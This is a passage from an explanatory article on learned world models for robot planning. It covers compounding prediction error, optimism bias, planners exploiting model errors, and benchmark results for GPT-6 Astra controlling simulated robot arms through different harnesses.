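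The Dreamer systems do most of this work in advance. A policy chooses actions inside the world model, the model predicts the resulting states and rewards, and training changes the policy to increase the predicted reward. The robot then runs the policy alone, without search. In the DayDreamer project, physical robots learned to walk and to handle objects this way. The policy is quick to run, but a new task usually needs a new reward and more training. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety research, points out that such a policy can keep the world model's biases even though it no longer uses the model. As with the rules that Soar saves, no planning steps remain to show where a bad action came from.

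Other systems first generate video of the future, then work out the actions. NEO, a humanoid robot from the Norwegian company 1X, starts from a camera image and a request in words. According to techAU, a video model generates footage of the finished task, and an inverse dynamics model then works out the movements that would produce what the footage shows. The robot pauses while it generates the video. 1X has demonstrated this with a toilet seat and a lunchbox, but techAU reports no success rates. Nvidia's Cosmos Policy instead uses a single video model to produce both the future images and the robot's actions.

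A latent planner predicts where actions lead, whereas NEO's video model starts with the outcome and could generate footage that the robot can't reproduce, such as a lid that rises before the fingers touch it. But a person can watch the video before the robot moves, which isn't possible with a list of latent numbers.

### Results on real robots

Most of the tests so far were in simulation. Assran and colleagues also tried V-JEPA 2-AC on Franka arms, a common research robot, in two laboratories absent from its training data. They compared it with a version of Nvidia's Cosmos video model (a different system from Cosmos Policy) that they had trained to respond to robot actions. They used CEM to search for actions with the Cosmos model. Zholus and colleagues also tested RoboJEPA on a Franka arm.

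| System | Task | Trials | Planning time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Grasp a cup | 20 | 16 s per action | 65% |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Grasp a box | 20 | 16 s per action | 25% |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Pick up and place a cup | 20 | 16 s per action | 80% |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Pick up and place a box | 20 | 16 s per action | 65% |
| Cosmos video model | Pick up and place a cup | 10 | 4 min per action | 0% |
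| Cosmos video model | Pick up and place a box | 10 | 4 min per action | 0% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Grasp an object | 30 | Several seconds per plan | 67% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Lift and hold an object | 30 | Several seconds per plan | 50% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Pick up and place an object | 30 | Several seconds per plan | 27% |

V-JEPA 2-AC takes 18 actions to pick up and place a cup, which requires about five minutes of planning. The video model needs more than an hour. Even with that much time, it could test only a tenth as many action sequences per round as V-JEPA 2-AC, so its failures may come partly from testing too few sequences rather than from bad predictions. RoboJEPA's shorter planning time depends on a cluster of GPUs connected to the robot.

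With so few trials, small differences could easily be luck. For example, V-JEPA 2-AC apparently placed cups more reliably than it grasped them (16 successes against 13), although it can't place a cup without grasping it first.

The 80% and 27% results for picking and placing come from different tasks, so the drop is not necessarily a step backwards. Assran and colleagues gave V-JEPA 2-AC three pictures in turn: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. This meant people had already divided the task into steps. RoboJEPA received only the final picture and had to find the intermediate steps itself.

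Zholus and colleagues also ran π0.5, a vision-language-action model, for 50 trials per task. It succeeded in 53% of the pick-and-place trials, about twice RoboJEPA's rate, but failed every trial that required lifting an object and holding it. They suspect that the word "lift" was rare in its training data, a problem that doesn't affect a planner that receives its goal as an image. The comparison is loose because π0.5 received written instructions and had different training.

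To make the goal pictures for RoboJEPA's tests, somebody moved the arm to its final position, put the object in place by hand, and took a photo. A robot that needs such a photo saves no work, because a person has to put the mug on the counter first to show it what to do. RoboJEPA's planner also kept the gripper at a fixed angle and searched only over its position and whether to open or close it, so it couldn't have poured from the mug.

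*World Action Planner* (2026) uses a vision-language model to direct the robot and a world model to generate images from two cameras. It adapted the world model to a real robot with 10 exploratory recordings, none of which showed the task succeeding. The robot then succeeded 70% of the time on one task and 60% on another. In one case, the world model correctly predicted how the robot would set down a can whose colour did not appear in those recordings.

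### No symbols to write, no preconditions to read

The clearest advantage of learned world models over PDDL is that nobody has to decide in advance which facts matter. Meta trained the V-JEPA 2 encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. Assran and colleagues then needed only about 62 hours of robot video to train the predictor, with no task descriptions, rewards or notes on which attempts had succeeded. They also needed matching records of the gripper's position, from which they calculated the actions. Failed attempts were useful too, because a missed grasp shows what happens when a gripper closes in the wrong place.

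Some facts that are easy to write into a planning model take a lot of training to learn. In the PDDL model of the mug errand, the robot holds the mug until it puts it down. RoboJEPA's planners with fewer than 2 billion parameters often opened the gripper by accident while carrying an object and dropped it. In simulation, Zholus and colleagues found that basic arm movement appeared after about 10²⁰ calculations of training, while pushing an object towards a target took about 100 times as many. More computing may not be enough to improve the models further, because the prediction error of the largest ones is already close to the lowest the researchers expect from the present data. They think further progress will need more varied recordings.

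A world model also has no written preconditions. An engineer who notices that the PDDL action doesn't require a dry mug can add that precondition. In a world model, whatever the network has learned about wet mugs is spread across millions or billions of parameters, so a validator such as VAL has no stated rules to check the plan against. If the model is wrong, the engineer has to collect more recordings, retrain it, and test whether the change has made anything else worse.

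Researchers can recover some of the missing information. Maes and colleagues trained small networks to predict physical quantities from LeWorldModel's latent states, and these networks located a block in a simulated pushing task almost perfectly. In *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the latent states themselves to match the robot's physical position and motion, which improved planning on all four of their simulated tasks. But these methods work only for quantities that somebody has thought to check. An engineer may know that the latent state contains the mug's position without knowing whether it also shows that the mug is full of hot coffee.

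Zholus and colleagues use a separate network to turn RoboJEPA's predictions into video. Watching this video is the nearest equivalent to reading the plan, but RoboJEPA predicts only one frame in four, and the other network generates the three in between. If the robot drops a mug, an engineer can compare the video with the camera recording to find roughly where they diverge, but the fingers may have slipped during frames that RoboJEPA never predicted.

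## Why world models go wrong, and why planning makes it worse

Once RoboJEPA's predicted video departs from the camera recording, later frames can drift further from it, because the model bases each prediction on the one before. This drift matters to a planner, which compares plans by where their rollouts end.

### How an error grows over a rollout

Suppose a robot pushes a mug across a table in small steps, and its world model predicts the mug's position after each one. Starting from a correct position, the prediction for a single step is wrong by at most e = 1 mm. From the second step on, the model also starts from a slightly wrong position, because it uses its own previous prediction. How much this matters depends on the sensitivity L, called a Lipschitz constant. The same push leaves two starting positions at most L times as far apart as they were before.

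Let Eₖ be the total error after k steps. The next step stretches the old error by a factor of at most L and adds a new error of at most e:

Eₖ₊₁ ≤ L × Eₖ + e

The rollout starts from the true position, so E₀ = 0. E₁ is then at most e, E₂ is at most e + Le, and E₃ is at most e + Le + L²e. After H steps, the series adds up to:

E_H ≤ e × (Lᴴ − 1) / (L − 1)

If L is exactly 1, the limit is e × H. With e = 1 mm, the formula gives these limits:

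| Sensitivity | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| L = 0.8 | 4.5 mm | 4.9 mm |
| L = 1 | 10 mm | 20 mm |
| L = 1.2 | 26 mm | 187 mm |

A mug sliding into a fitted holder has a sensitivity below 1, because the holder brings slightly different starting positions together. A finger pushing a mug off-centre can have a sensitivity above 1, because each push also turns the mug and changes how the next push moves it. According to *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026), values above 1 are normal in tasks with a lot of contact.

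*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) contains an early version of this bound. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) derives it for latent world models, using the sensitivity of the learned model. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves the same formula using the sensitivity of the real system. When the assumptions of both versions hold, the smaller bound applies.

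The bound is often very loose. It assumes that every step has the largest possible error and that all the errors point in the same direction. If L is 1, twenty errors of 1 mm in random directions typically add up to about 4.5 mm, not 20 mm. The bound also applies the worst sensitivity to every step, although a robot may spend most of a task moving its arm through empty air, where errors usually grow less. With L = 1.2 and an error of 1 mm per step, the bound after 50 steps is about 45 metres, which is too large to help predict where a mug will be on a table.

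The real error can also exceed the limit if the assumptions fail. At the edge of the table, a difference of 1 mm can decide whether the mug stands or falls, and no reasonable value of L accounts for that. The one-step limit e also has to hold at every step of the rollout, including in situations the training data never covered.

Engineers can directly measure how prediction errors grow. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022) does this by applying a model repeatedly and comparing each predicted state with the true one.

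A model can avoid this build-up of error by predicting the state 20 steps ahead in one jump. *Beyond Myopic World Models* shows that this gives a tighter limit on the error whenever the jump's error is smaller than the limit for the whole rollout, which is most likely when L is above 1. Replanning from a fresh image also helps, but the robot still chooses its next action based on the end of a rollout, where the error is largest.

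### What the recordings leave out

The one-step error varies from one part of a task to another. A robot may take half a second to close its fingers around a mug and 20 seconds to carry it. A model can therefore have a low average error and still predict the grasp badly, even though the grasp determines whether the robot picks up the mug.

Friction is hard to learn from images because a wet mug can look just like a dry one. The same picture and the same action can then lead to two different outcomes, and the model cannot predict which. Rare accidents may not appear in the recordings. Failed attempts are often missing too, because people usually record demonstrations to show how to do a task.

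*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) treats many such errors as extrapolation. The encoder, the predictor and the decoder that turns predictions back into pictures have learned from a limited set of situations, and each can fail outside it. The result may still look realistic. If the encoder misplaces the mug, the later stages carry the mistake forward and can enlarge it, so an engineer has to find which stage failed first.

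A lack of recorded failures can even allow a model to ignore the robot's actions. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified case that if every starting image in the recordings comes with only one action sequence, a model can match every recorded outcome using the image alone. A trained network won't necessarily ignore the actions, but nothing in the data prevents it.

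### Hand-built simulators have a gap too

A simulator with hand-written physics doesn't need recordings of every kind of collision, but it differs from reality, a problem roboticists call the sim-to-real gap. In *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a learned world model instead, partly because policies that rely on camera images often transfer badly from conventional simulators. They also say that earlier learned models struggled with long rollouts and realistic failures, so neither kind of model is clearly better.

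System identification can narrow the sim-to-real gap by measuring the real system and setting the simulator's parameters to match. For example, if a mug starts sliding at v = 0.5 metres per second and stops after d = 4 cm, its friction coefficient is v²/(2gd), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The engineer enters the result, about 0.32, in the simulator. This method can correct only the parameters the simulator has. If the simulator has no parameter for a sticky table, measurements on a sticky table will produce a misleading friction coefficient.

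Domain randomisation instead trains a policy in many versions of the simulator, in the hope that reality falls somewhere among them. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) distinguishes visual randomisation, which varies things like lighting and backgrounds, from dynamics randomisation, which varies things like mass and friction. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, says the method reduces every kind of reality gap and saves engineers much of the calibration work.

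Wide randomisation can make a policy perform worse. A policy trained to hold mugs with friction coefficients from 0.1 to 0.6 may learn to grip everything hard enough to hold the most slippery mug, and then crush a paper cup. *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025) cites experiments in which varying the camera's position helped a policy transfer to a real robot, but varying it too much could hurt transfer.

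*How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) compares the two methods under a fixed measurement budget. A few measured runs closed most of the gap. When any measurements were available, training at the estimated parameter values worked better than randomising around them. This result applies when measurements can determine the parameters. A household robot can't measure every mug before touching it, so it will probably still need some randomisation.

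### Predicting success for actions that fail

If a world model has learned mostly from successful attempts, it may predict success almost regardless of what the robot does. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, call this optimism bias and tested 12 model configurations for it. They altered successful actions to imitate six common failures:

- gripping too weakly
- letting go too early
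- letting the object slip while carrying it
- making unsteady contact
- tilting the wrist
- overshooting the object

Some models received the altered actions as motor commands, and others received them as written descriptions. Nine of the 12 configurations predicted failure for fewer than half of the altered actions.

In the clearest comparison, further training on successful attempts made the bias worse. It raised the task completion score of the 2-billion-parameter version of DreamDojo from 14% to 92%, but cut its score for predicting failures from 48.7% to 23.1%. The larger 14-billion-parameter version scored even lower on failures, at 12.8% both before and after the extra training.

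The video model Wan 2.1 had the best score, 87.2%, but this may be because its low visual quality limited its ability to produce a recognisable success, a problem Yang and colleagues warn about.

A more serious problem is that Yang and colleagues assumed the altered actions would fail. When Xu and colleagues tested similar alterations in simulation, 1,196 of the 1,680 altered sequences still completed the task. The robots and the size of the alterations differed, so this result doesn't invalidate MiraBench's scores, but some of the predicted successes it counts as errors may have been correct.

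Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by using only verified outcomes. They tested Cosmos Policy's score for how likely a task is to succeed. The score averaged 0.601 for 484 action sequences that had failed and 0.603 for the matching successful sequences, so the actions made almost no difference to it.

Their repair, called CureWM, creates training data in three steps:

1. Take a successful demonstration and alter its actions from a chosen moment onwards, by different amounts.
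2. Run every altered sequence, in simulation or on the robot, and record whether it succeeds.
3. Train the existing model further on both the failures and the successes, along with its original data.

The altered and original sequences share the same beginning, so the model gets examples in which the outcome depends on the action.

After ordinary further training, Cosmos Policy still predicted success for 80% of the failed sequences. CureWM reduced this to between 30% and 43% across four training runs. In the main run, the chance that the model scored a randomly chosen successful sequence above a randomly chosen failed one rose from about 50% to 74%.

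But false alarms also became more common. The model predicted failure for 38% of successful sequences, up from 31%, and for 68% of those with a tilted wrist, up from 35%. On a household robot, a false alarm could mean rejecting a grasp that would have worked. On another set of tasks, LIBERO-10, the model predicted failure for nearly everything, so its low rate of false successes there doesn't show that it could tell success from failure.

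Xu and colleagues also tested CureWM on a Franka arm that picked up a cup and put it down. They used Ctrl-World, a video-generating model, and checked whether the predicted final image was closer to a recorded success or a recorded failure. A model further trained only on successes predicted a final image closer to success for 27 of 30 failed attempts. With CureWM, the number fell to 10. In a smaller blind test, three people watched the predicted videos of 15 failed attempts. By majority vote, they judged that eight showed success without CureWM and none did with it.

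The improvement was narrow. Repairing the model on cup failures did not measurably help it predict failures with cubes, and better predictions did not make robots better at tasks. In one simulated kitchen test, a version of Cosmos Policy trained on failed grasps opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28 before the repair. Longer training raised this to 26. Using the repaired scores to choose between possible actions brought no clear benefit.

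### The plan that looks best

A planner makes model errors more harmful because it executes the plan with the highest predicted score. A plan can have a high predicted score because it is good, or because the model has overestimated its score.

Suppose a planner compares 300 plans that would all leave the mug 10 cm from its target. Its predictions of that distance are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 2 cm. Picking the plan with the lowest prediction introduces a bias, because the lowest of 300 such errors is, on average, about 2.9 standard deviations below zero. The chosen plan appears to leave the mug about 4 cm from the target, but when the robot executes it, the mug ends up 10 cm away.

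In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), Smith and Winkler described this effect in business decisions. With three equally good options, the one that looks best is overestimated by 0.85 standard deviations on average. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives about two standard deviations for 30 options. The effect grows slowly with the number of options, and would reach only about 3.8 standard deviations with 9,000 independent options.

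Smith and Winkler's remedy uses Bayes' rule to pull each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and pulls harder on less reliable estimates. If all the predictions are equally reliable and the prior expectation is the same for every plan, this makes the forecast more realistic but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the robot still executes the same plan. The correction can change the robot's choice only if the planner has some information about which predictions are less reliable.

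Real planners don't match the calculation exactly. A model tends to make the same errors on similar plans, so 300 samples give it fewer than 300 independent chances to be wrong. But the cross-entropy method (CEM) samples each new round of plans near the best-scoring plans from the previous round. If those plans scored well because of an error in the model, the next round searches more thoroughly around that error.

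### When a longer search finds a worse plan

Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured how much damage this does in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*. They ran CEM with DINO-WM on the Wall task, where a simulated agent must go through a door to get from one room to another. On each of 148 problems, they used 300 samples per round and executed the current plan after every round. More rounds should normally produce better plans.

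Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling throughout the 30 rounds. CEM found a working plan at some point for 122 problems, but its final plan failed on 64 of them (52%).

Tian and colleagues compare such plans to adversarial images. If a program adjusts a mosaic of coloured blocks until an image classifier labels it a cat with high confidence, the result may look nothing like a cat. A planner can likewise adjust a plan until the world model predicts success, even though the plan will fail.

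The effect is common but not universal. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, that share was at most 8%.

They also looked for a score that would flag the bad plans, using only problems that CEM had solved at some point. On their scale, a perfect score rates 1 and random guessing rates 0.5. The predicted cost rated 0.51 on the Wall task and 0.55 on a task with a robot arm and a cube. The distance between the predicted ending and the training data did slightly worse than guessing. The best score they tried reached only 0.63. The search had already selected plans whose predicted endings looked like real successes, so those endings did little to distinguish bad plans from good ones.

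Most of the trouble on the Wall task was traced to a mistake in the training data. One unit of action moved the agent two units in the images but only one unit in the stored position labels. The model learned both scales, and its ordinary test error looked normal. The planner found plans with oversized actions that exploited the conflict. After further training on corrected labels, the success rate rose from 39% to between 82% and 85%.

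The same problem appears in a different kind of search. Liu and colleagues, who built CriticJEPA, studied a planner that repeatedly adjusts its actions in the direction that lowers the predicted cost. On AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze, the actual error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 during the first 10 adjustments but was 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling, and the gap between predicted and actual error nearly doubled.

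### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues' remedy compares a plan's actions with the movement that the model predicts for them. They train a small network to do the reverse of the predictor's job. It receives two consecutive states and estimates the actions that led from one to the other. If the plan contains a large push but the predicted states look like the result of a small one, the mismatch counts against the plan:

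new cost = predicted cost + λ × mismatch

The penalty has weight λ. Tian and colleagues call this the round-trip check, because it goes from actions to predicted states and back.

DINO-WM predicts one state for every block of five actions, and different blocks can lead to the same place. For example, moving right twice and then pausing three times ends in the same place as pausing first and then moving. The individual actions therefore can't be recovered from the states before and after a block, so the check compares only the sum of the actions. A version that tried to recover each action penalised good plans for harmless differences and performed worse.

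Several of the remedies ran on the same 148 Wall problems, which makes them easy to compare:

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| CEM, 30 rounds | 39% |
| CEM with actions kept within the range of the training data | 52% |
| CEM stopped at its best round | 56% |
| Penalty where several predictors disagree | 61% |
| Check on individual actions | 64% |
| Round-trip check | 76% |
| Further training on corrected labels | 82–85% |

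The round-trip check raised success on the cube task from 64% to 79% without anyone having to find the labelling mistake. It left the world model unchanged and added at most 3.1% to planning time.

These figures are for robots that carry out a whole plan without looking again. With replanning, CEM reached 88% success on the Wall task without the check and 89% with it. The check made little difference partly because the standard settings there stop each search after 10 rounds, before the plans deteriorate. On the cube task, the check still raised success with replanning from 70% to 81%. Replanning also requires that the robot get another chance, which it doesn't if the first plan knocks the mug off the table.

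The check did not significantly help planners that rarely lost good plans, and their success was sometimes lower with it. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend first running a planner on about 50 problems, executing its plan after every round, and adding the check only if the search often abandons plans that work. They tested only in simulation, where a failed plan does no harm.

### Which repairs work, and when

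The safety survey by Wang and colleagues calls an error decision-critical if it changes, for example, which plan ranks first or whether a plan counts as feasible. This distinction is useful for deciding which errors to repair. Average prediction error does not separate a mistake about the colour of a wall, which can leave the robot's route unchanged, from a small mistake about the position of the door, which can send the robot into the wall.

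**Failure data** can be used to correct the model itself. Sommer and Schilling found that LeWorldModel sometimes predicted that a cube would attach itself to the robot arm after a missed grasp. Improving the search could not fix this, because a missed grasp scored well under the model's predictions. They ran the planner in simulation, recorded the results, trained the world model further on the recordings, and then retrained the planner. The success rate rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with LeWorldModel and from 85.3% to 93.3% with another world model, PLDM. False predictions of successful grasps became much rarer, but Sommer and Schilling say that the retrained planner still exploited model errors to some extent.

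How much a model learns from failures depends on which failures it is trained on. Xu and colleagues compared training on 140 failures from a robot policy's own attempts with training on 140 from altered demonstrations. Successful actions scored on average only 0.014 higher than failed ones after training on the policy's failures, but 0.124 higher after training on the altered demonstrations. Sommer and Schilling did benefit from their planner's own failures, perhaps because the planner's search had led it to situations where the model was wrong. Zhang and colleagues point out that collecting varied, labelled failures on real robots is expensive.

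**Uncertainty penalties** are meant to keep the planner away from situations where the model is unreliable. The usual method trains several predictors and penalizes plans where they disagree, since they tend to differ most where data is scarce. This gives the planner the information about reliability that Smith and Winkler's correction needs. But predictors trained on the same faulty recordings can all make the same mistake, which may be why the penalty reached only 61% on the Wall task. A penalty can also make a robot avoid an unfamiliar action that would have worked.

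**Consistency checks** such as the round trip catch plans whose actions and predicted results don't fit together, and they need neither failures nor several predictors. But if a model predicts that a correct closing movement will lift a mug that is glued to the table, the actions and the predicted movement fit together, so the check doesn't detect the error.

*MEND* (2026) describes a different check, which needs no labelled failures. A detector examines the predicted latent state, finds the parts of the scene that look suspicious, and moves them back towards states that look valid. It may be less reliable on plans from a long search, because Tian and colleagues found that the predicted endings of their bad plans looked as realistic as real images.

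Using the model only to judge proposals limits how far the search can exploit the model's errors. CriticJEPA does this with proposals from a network trained on recordings.

This works because comparing a few sensible plans is easier than searching for the best one. If a model overrates every plan by the same amount, the ranking stays correct. But a search that keeps adjusting actions can exploit any small local error and end up with a plan that looks much better than it is. Liu and colleagues had the same model rank both kinds of plan. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.28 for proposals and −0.03 for plans from the long search, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

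CriticJEPA can also make a few small adjustments to each proposal, with a penalty for moving far from it. On AntMaze, five adjustments raised success from the original planner's 67.6% to 89.1%, with 26 times less computing. Executing a single proposal without judging it succeeded only 44.7% of the time, so the world model contributed to the improvement. In tests on one of the models, two adjustments worked better than none or 20.

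The world model can only choose among the plans the network proposes, so it can't help when none of them work. If a cereal box blocks the usual way to a mug and no recording shows a robot reaching around a box, the network may not propose any plan that works. Using the world model to judge proposals also added nothing on a cube task, where a single proposal already succeeded every time.

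## From a correct decision to a successful movement

A robot with the right plan may still fail to carry it out. In 2026, several research groups measured how much these failures reduce robots' success rates, mostly by giving one general-purpose model different ways to control the same simulated arms.

### GPT-6 Astra without robot training

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, tested whether GPT-6 Astra could control a robot directly, although nobody had trained it on robot data for the purpose. They used RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tabletop tasks for a robot with two arms. Their harness, the software that connects the model to the robot's sensors and controls, is called RoboProbe. At each turn, the model receives three camera images, the positions of both grippers and a description of the task. It replies with target positions for one or both grippers.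 Ordinary path-planning software then moves the arms, and at the next turn the model also receives the distance between each gripper's final position and its target.

GPT-6 Astra completed 22.5% of 2,100 attempts, which put it above all 40 trained policies on the leaderboard as of 10 September 2026. Two other language models each completed less than 2% with the same harness, so the harness alone can't explain the result.

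The comparison wasn't quite even. The language models also received text from the benchmark's wiki that describes each task and its scoring stages, and nobody reran the trained policies with that text. GPT-6 Astra's lead over the best of them, DM0.5, was only about three percentage points, so I would not rest much on the ranking. The results by type of task differ far more:

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
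|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |

GPT-6 Astra solved an equation-building task in 40% of attempts, while no trained policy ever solved it. GPT-6 Astra never inserted tubes into a rack successfully, which DM0.5 did in 59% of attempts. In a task based on mahjong, the robot has to find the tile that matches its opponent's play and add it to a row. Zhang and colleagues show an attempt in which GPT-6 Astra picks the correct tile, but the model failed to complete the task in any of its 50 attempts. One trained policy completed it in 90% of attempts.

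A worked example didn't help. On 340 matched attempts, success fell from 22.9% to 17.9% when the model first received pictures of a successful attempt in a different layout, and to 12.9% when it received a written description of one. Zhang and colleagues suggest, only as a hypothesis, that the model may have already understood the tasks, so the example addressed a problem it didn't have. But they say their results can't separate poor physical understanding from the limits of the cameras and controls.

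### Auriga: the same model with and without an arm

Removing the robot arm is one way to separate a decision from its execution. In *Auriga Technical Report*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra choose an object and a series of positions for it, and the simulator moved the object directly through those positions. The object still stopped if it hit something, and it settled under gravity at the end. The model had to find the object and choose every position from its own observations.

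They ran five attempts at each of the 42 RoboDojo tasks, 210 in all, and compared the results with RoboProbe and with their own harness, Auriga:

| Type of task | No arm | RoboProbe | Auriga |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 67.5% | 30.0% | 67.5% |
| Generalisation | 81.7% | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| Memory | 96.7% | 40.8% | 90.0% |
| Long tasks | 70.0% | 7.5% | 45.0% |
| Precision | 65.0% | 2.5% | 50.0% |
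| Average | 76.2% | 22.5% | 59.2% |

The gap between the arm-free condition and RoboProbe is 76.2 − 22.5 = 53.7 percentage points. Auriga recovers 59.2 − 22.5 = 36.7 points, or 68.3% of the gap. The same calculation gives 100% for open-ended tasks and 76% for precision, but only 23% for generalisation. These breakdowns are rough because each task type has at most 60 attempts. For example, Auriga's 50% on precision fell to 38.5% in a much larger evaluation.

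The arm-free action leaves out reaching, grasping and holding, so the robot can't drop the object or hit its wrist on the side of a box. It also never has to pass the object to its other arm because the first can't reach the target. This removes execution errors and any prediction errors about the grasp. State errors remain, because the model's estimate of where an object is can still be wrong, and they presumably account for some of the 24% of attempts that failed even without an arm.

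The 53.7-point gap probably overstates how much the arm alone reduces performance. The arm-free attempts ran in Auriga's harness, which has tools for measuring 3D positions that RoboProbe lacks, so part of the gap comes from better information. RoboProbe also ran at medium reasoning effort, while the arm-free attempts and Auriga's ordinary ones both ran at high. Comparing those two is fairer, and they differ by 17 points.

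### Preview, tolerance and stopping

With Auriga, the model describes a whole sequence at once, such as approaching a mug, closing the gripper, lifting, carrying and letting go. The harness plans the complete movement while the simulation is paused. As a preview, it draws the gripper's path on the camera image and estimates how long each part will take and how close the arms will come to obstacles the model has listed. If any part is impossible, the robot does not move. If the model accepts the preview, the robot carries out exactly that movement.

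A preview can also keep the robot from starting a correction it doesn't have time to finish. In one attempt, the model detected a misaligned block with only 55 simulation steps left. It previewed a correction that needed 95 steps, then one that needed 57, and finally one that needed 51. The robot executed only the last, which worked.

After each movement, Auriga compares the gripper's actual position with the previewed one. The default tolerance is 10 mm in position and 0.15 radians, or about 9 degrees, in orientation. The model can set a different tolerance for any movement, so a tight insertion can have a stricter check than a move across the table. If the gripper misses by more than the tolerance, the robot stops and holds its pose. The model then receives a new image, the size of the miss, and a list of the movements that didn't run.

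If one finger lands on the rim while the robot is lowering a mug into a box, the arm stops too high. Without the check, the next command would open the gripper and drop the mug from that height. The arm follows its planned path closely in free space, so a large deviation almost always means it has touched something.

The check can't detect a mug that slides out of the gripper, because the empty gripper may still go exactly where it should. To catch such cases, the model can add a checkpoint where the robot pauses for a new image, for instance after the lift. It can also have the robot pause or continue depending on how far the fingers closed.

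The developers removed these features one at a time and ran 50 attempts for each test, on tasks that varied from test to test:

| Feature removed | Successes with it | Successes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera calibration and 3D measurements | 46 | 30 |
| Preview | 42 | 36 |
| Estimate of clearance | 36 | 31 |
| Stopping outside the tolerance | 36 | 34 |

A difference of two attempts in 50 could easily be chance, so the evidence for stopping is weak on its own. The 3D measurements mattered most, since only 65% of first grasps held without them. Much of what looks like clumsy execution therefore seems to be state error.

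In another test, the model wrote programs to control the robot. All 30 attempts succeeded with previews and reports, and 20 succeeded when programs could move the robot without either. Three programs in the second group requested a movement that stopped early, but each still exited normally, one after issuing eight more actions.

Auriga completed 57.7% of the full benchmark's 6,300 attempts, the best result on the leaderboard. GO-3 Nano Preview, which combines an agent with a trained policy, completed 56.4% and did far better on precision, with 76.0% against Auriga's 38.5%. Trained policies without an agent had also passed RoboProbe's score by then, and the best reached 35%.

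Auriga's developers went through 13 versions, studying failures across RoboDojo's tasks, before they froze the design, so it may suit that benchmark particularly well. According to the *Auriga Technical Report*, the frozen harness also completed 73.2% of 250 attempts in the simulated kitchens of RoboCasa365. But that benchmark provides accurate 3D coordinates and live readings of the conditions that count as success, which a robot would not have in a real kitchen.

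### Why the same model reached 92% on another benchmark

*Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang, 2026) also had GPT-6 Astra choose every gripper position, this time on RoboMME, a set of 16 simulated tasks in which the robot has to remember something, such as which container hides a cube. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 737 of 800 attempts (92.1%), while the best trained system on the leaderboard scored 60.8%. Human players scored 90.5%, but they chose from ready-made skills that a planner with full knowledge of the simulation carried out.

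Several features of the tasks and the setup could explain the difference from RoboProbe's 22.5%. The clearest is how much image history the model had. Jedlicki and colleagues kept images from the whole attempt in the model's context, whereas RoboProbe kept only those from the last two turns. On RoboDojo's own memory tasks, success rose from 38.7% with RoboProbe to 93.0% with Auriga, which lets the model retrieve old images. Auriga differs from RoboProbe in other ways too, but the low memory score clearly wasn't a fixed limit of the model.

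RoboMME's tasks are also shorter. The model needed an average of 9.5 calls per attempt, compared with 47.5 for Auriga on RoboDojo, so it had fewer chances to make a mistake. The robot has only one arm, so the model doesn't have to coordinate two. Most tasks involve simple contact, such as picking up a cube or a container, though the model also inserted a peg in 92% of attempts.

Two tasks, each with a success rate of 54%, account for 46 of the 63 failures. In one, the robot presses a button to stop a sliding cube on a target during a particular pass. In 12 of this task's 23 failures, the robot accidentally pressed the button with its fingertips while getting into position. In the other 11, it pressed too late. The model's final notes always included the pass it was waiting for, although Jedlicki and colleagues did not check whether the model had counted correctly.

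The other difficult task is to move a cube as shown in a video. The model often pushed the cube correctly but reported the task complete with its gripper still closed, which the benchmark requires to be open at the end. All 23 failures were of this kind, and they reflect a misunderstanding of the finishing condition more than an inability to push a cube. Jedlicki and colleagues developed their setup partly on the test episodes, so the 92.1% result may be somewhat inflated.

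Results from other simulations fit this account. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra completed 73.2% of short tasks, 27.3% of long ones and 11.3% of those that required high precision and a lot of contact. Letting it call a trained policy raised its overall success from 46.7% to 56.0%, but the precise tasks remained unsolved. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 11.1% of tasks designed to be easy to understand but to require exact alignment and combined turning and sliding movements.

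Precise contact therefore appears to be hard for the model even when the task needs little interpretation. None of these studies varied history, length and precision separately on the same tasks, so we can't say how much of the difference each factor explains.

### JustRUA: changing the harness step by step

For the harness, at least, there is a more controlled comparison. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *JustRUA*, started from RoboProbe's harness and added features in sequence, with the same model and the same 111 attempts across all 42 RoboDojo tasks. Their score runs from 0 to 100 and gives partial credit, so it is higher than the success rate:

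| Harness | Score | Success |
|---|---|---|
| RoboProbe's harness | 29.7 | 22.5% |
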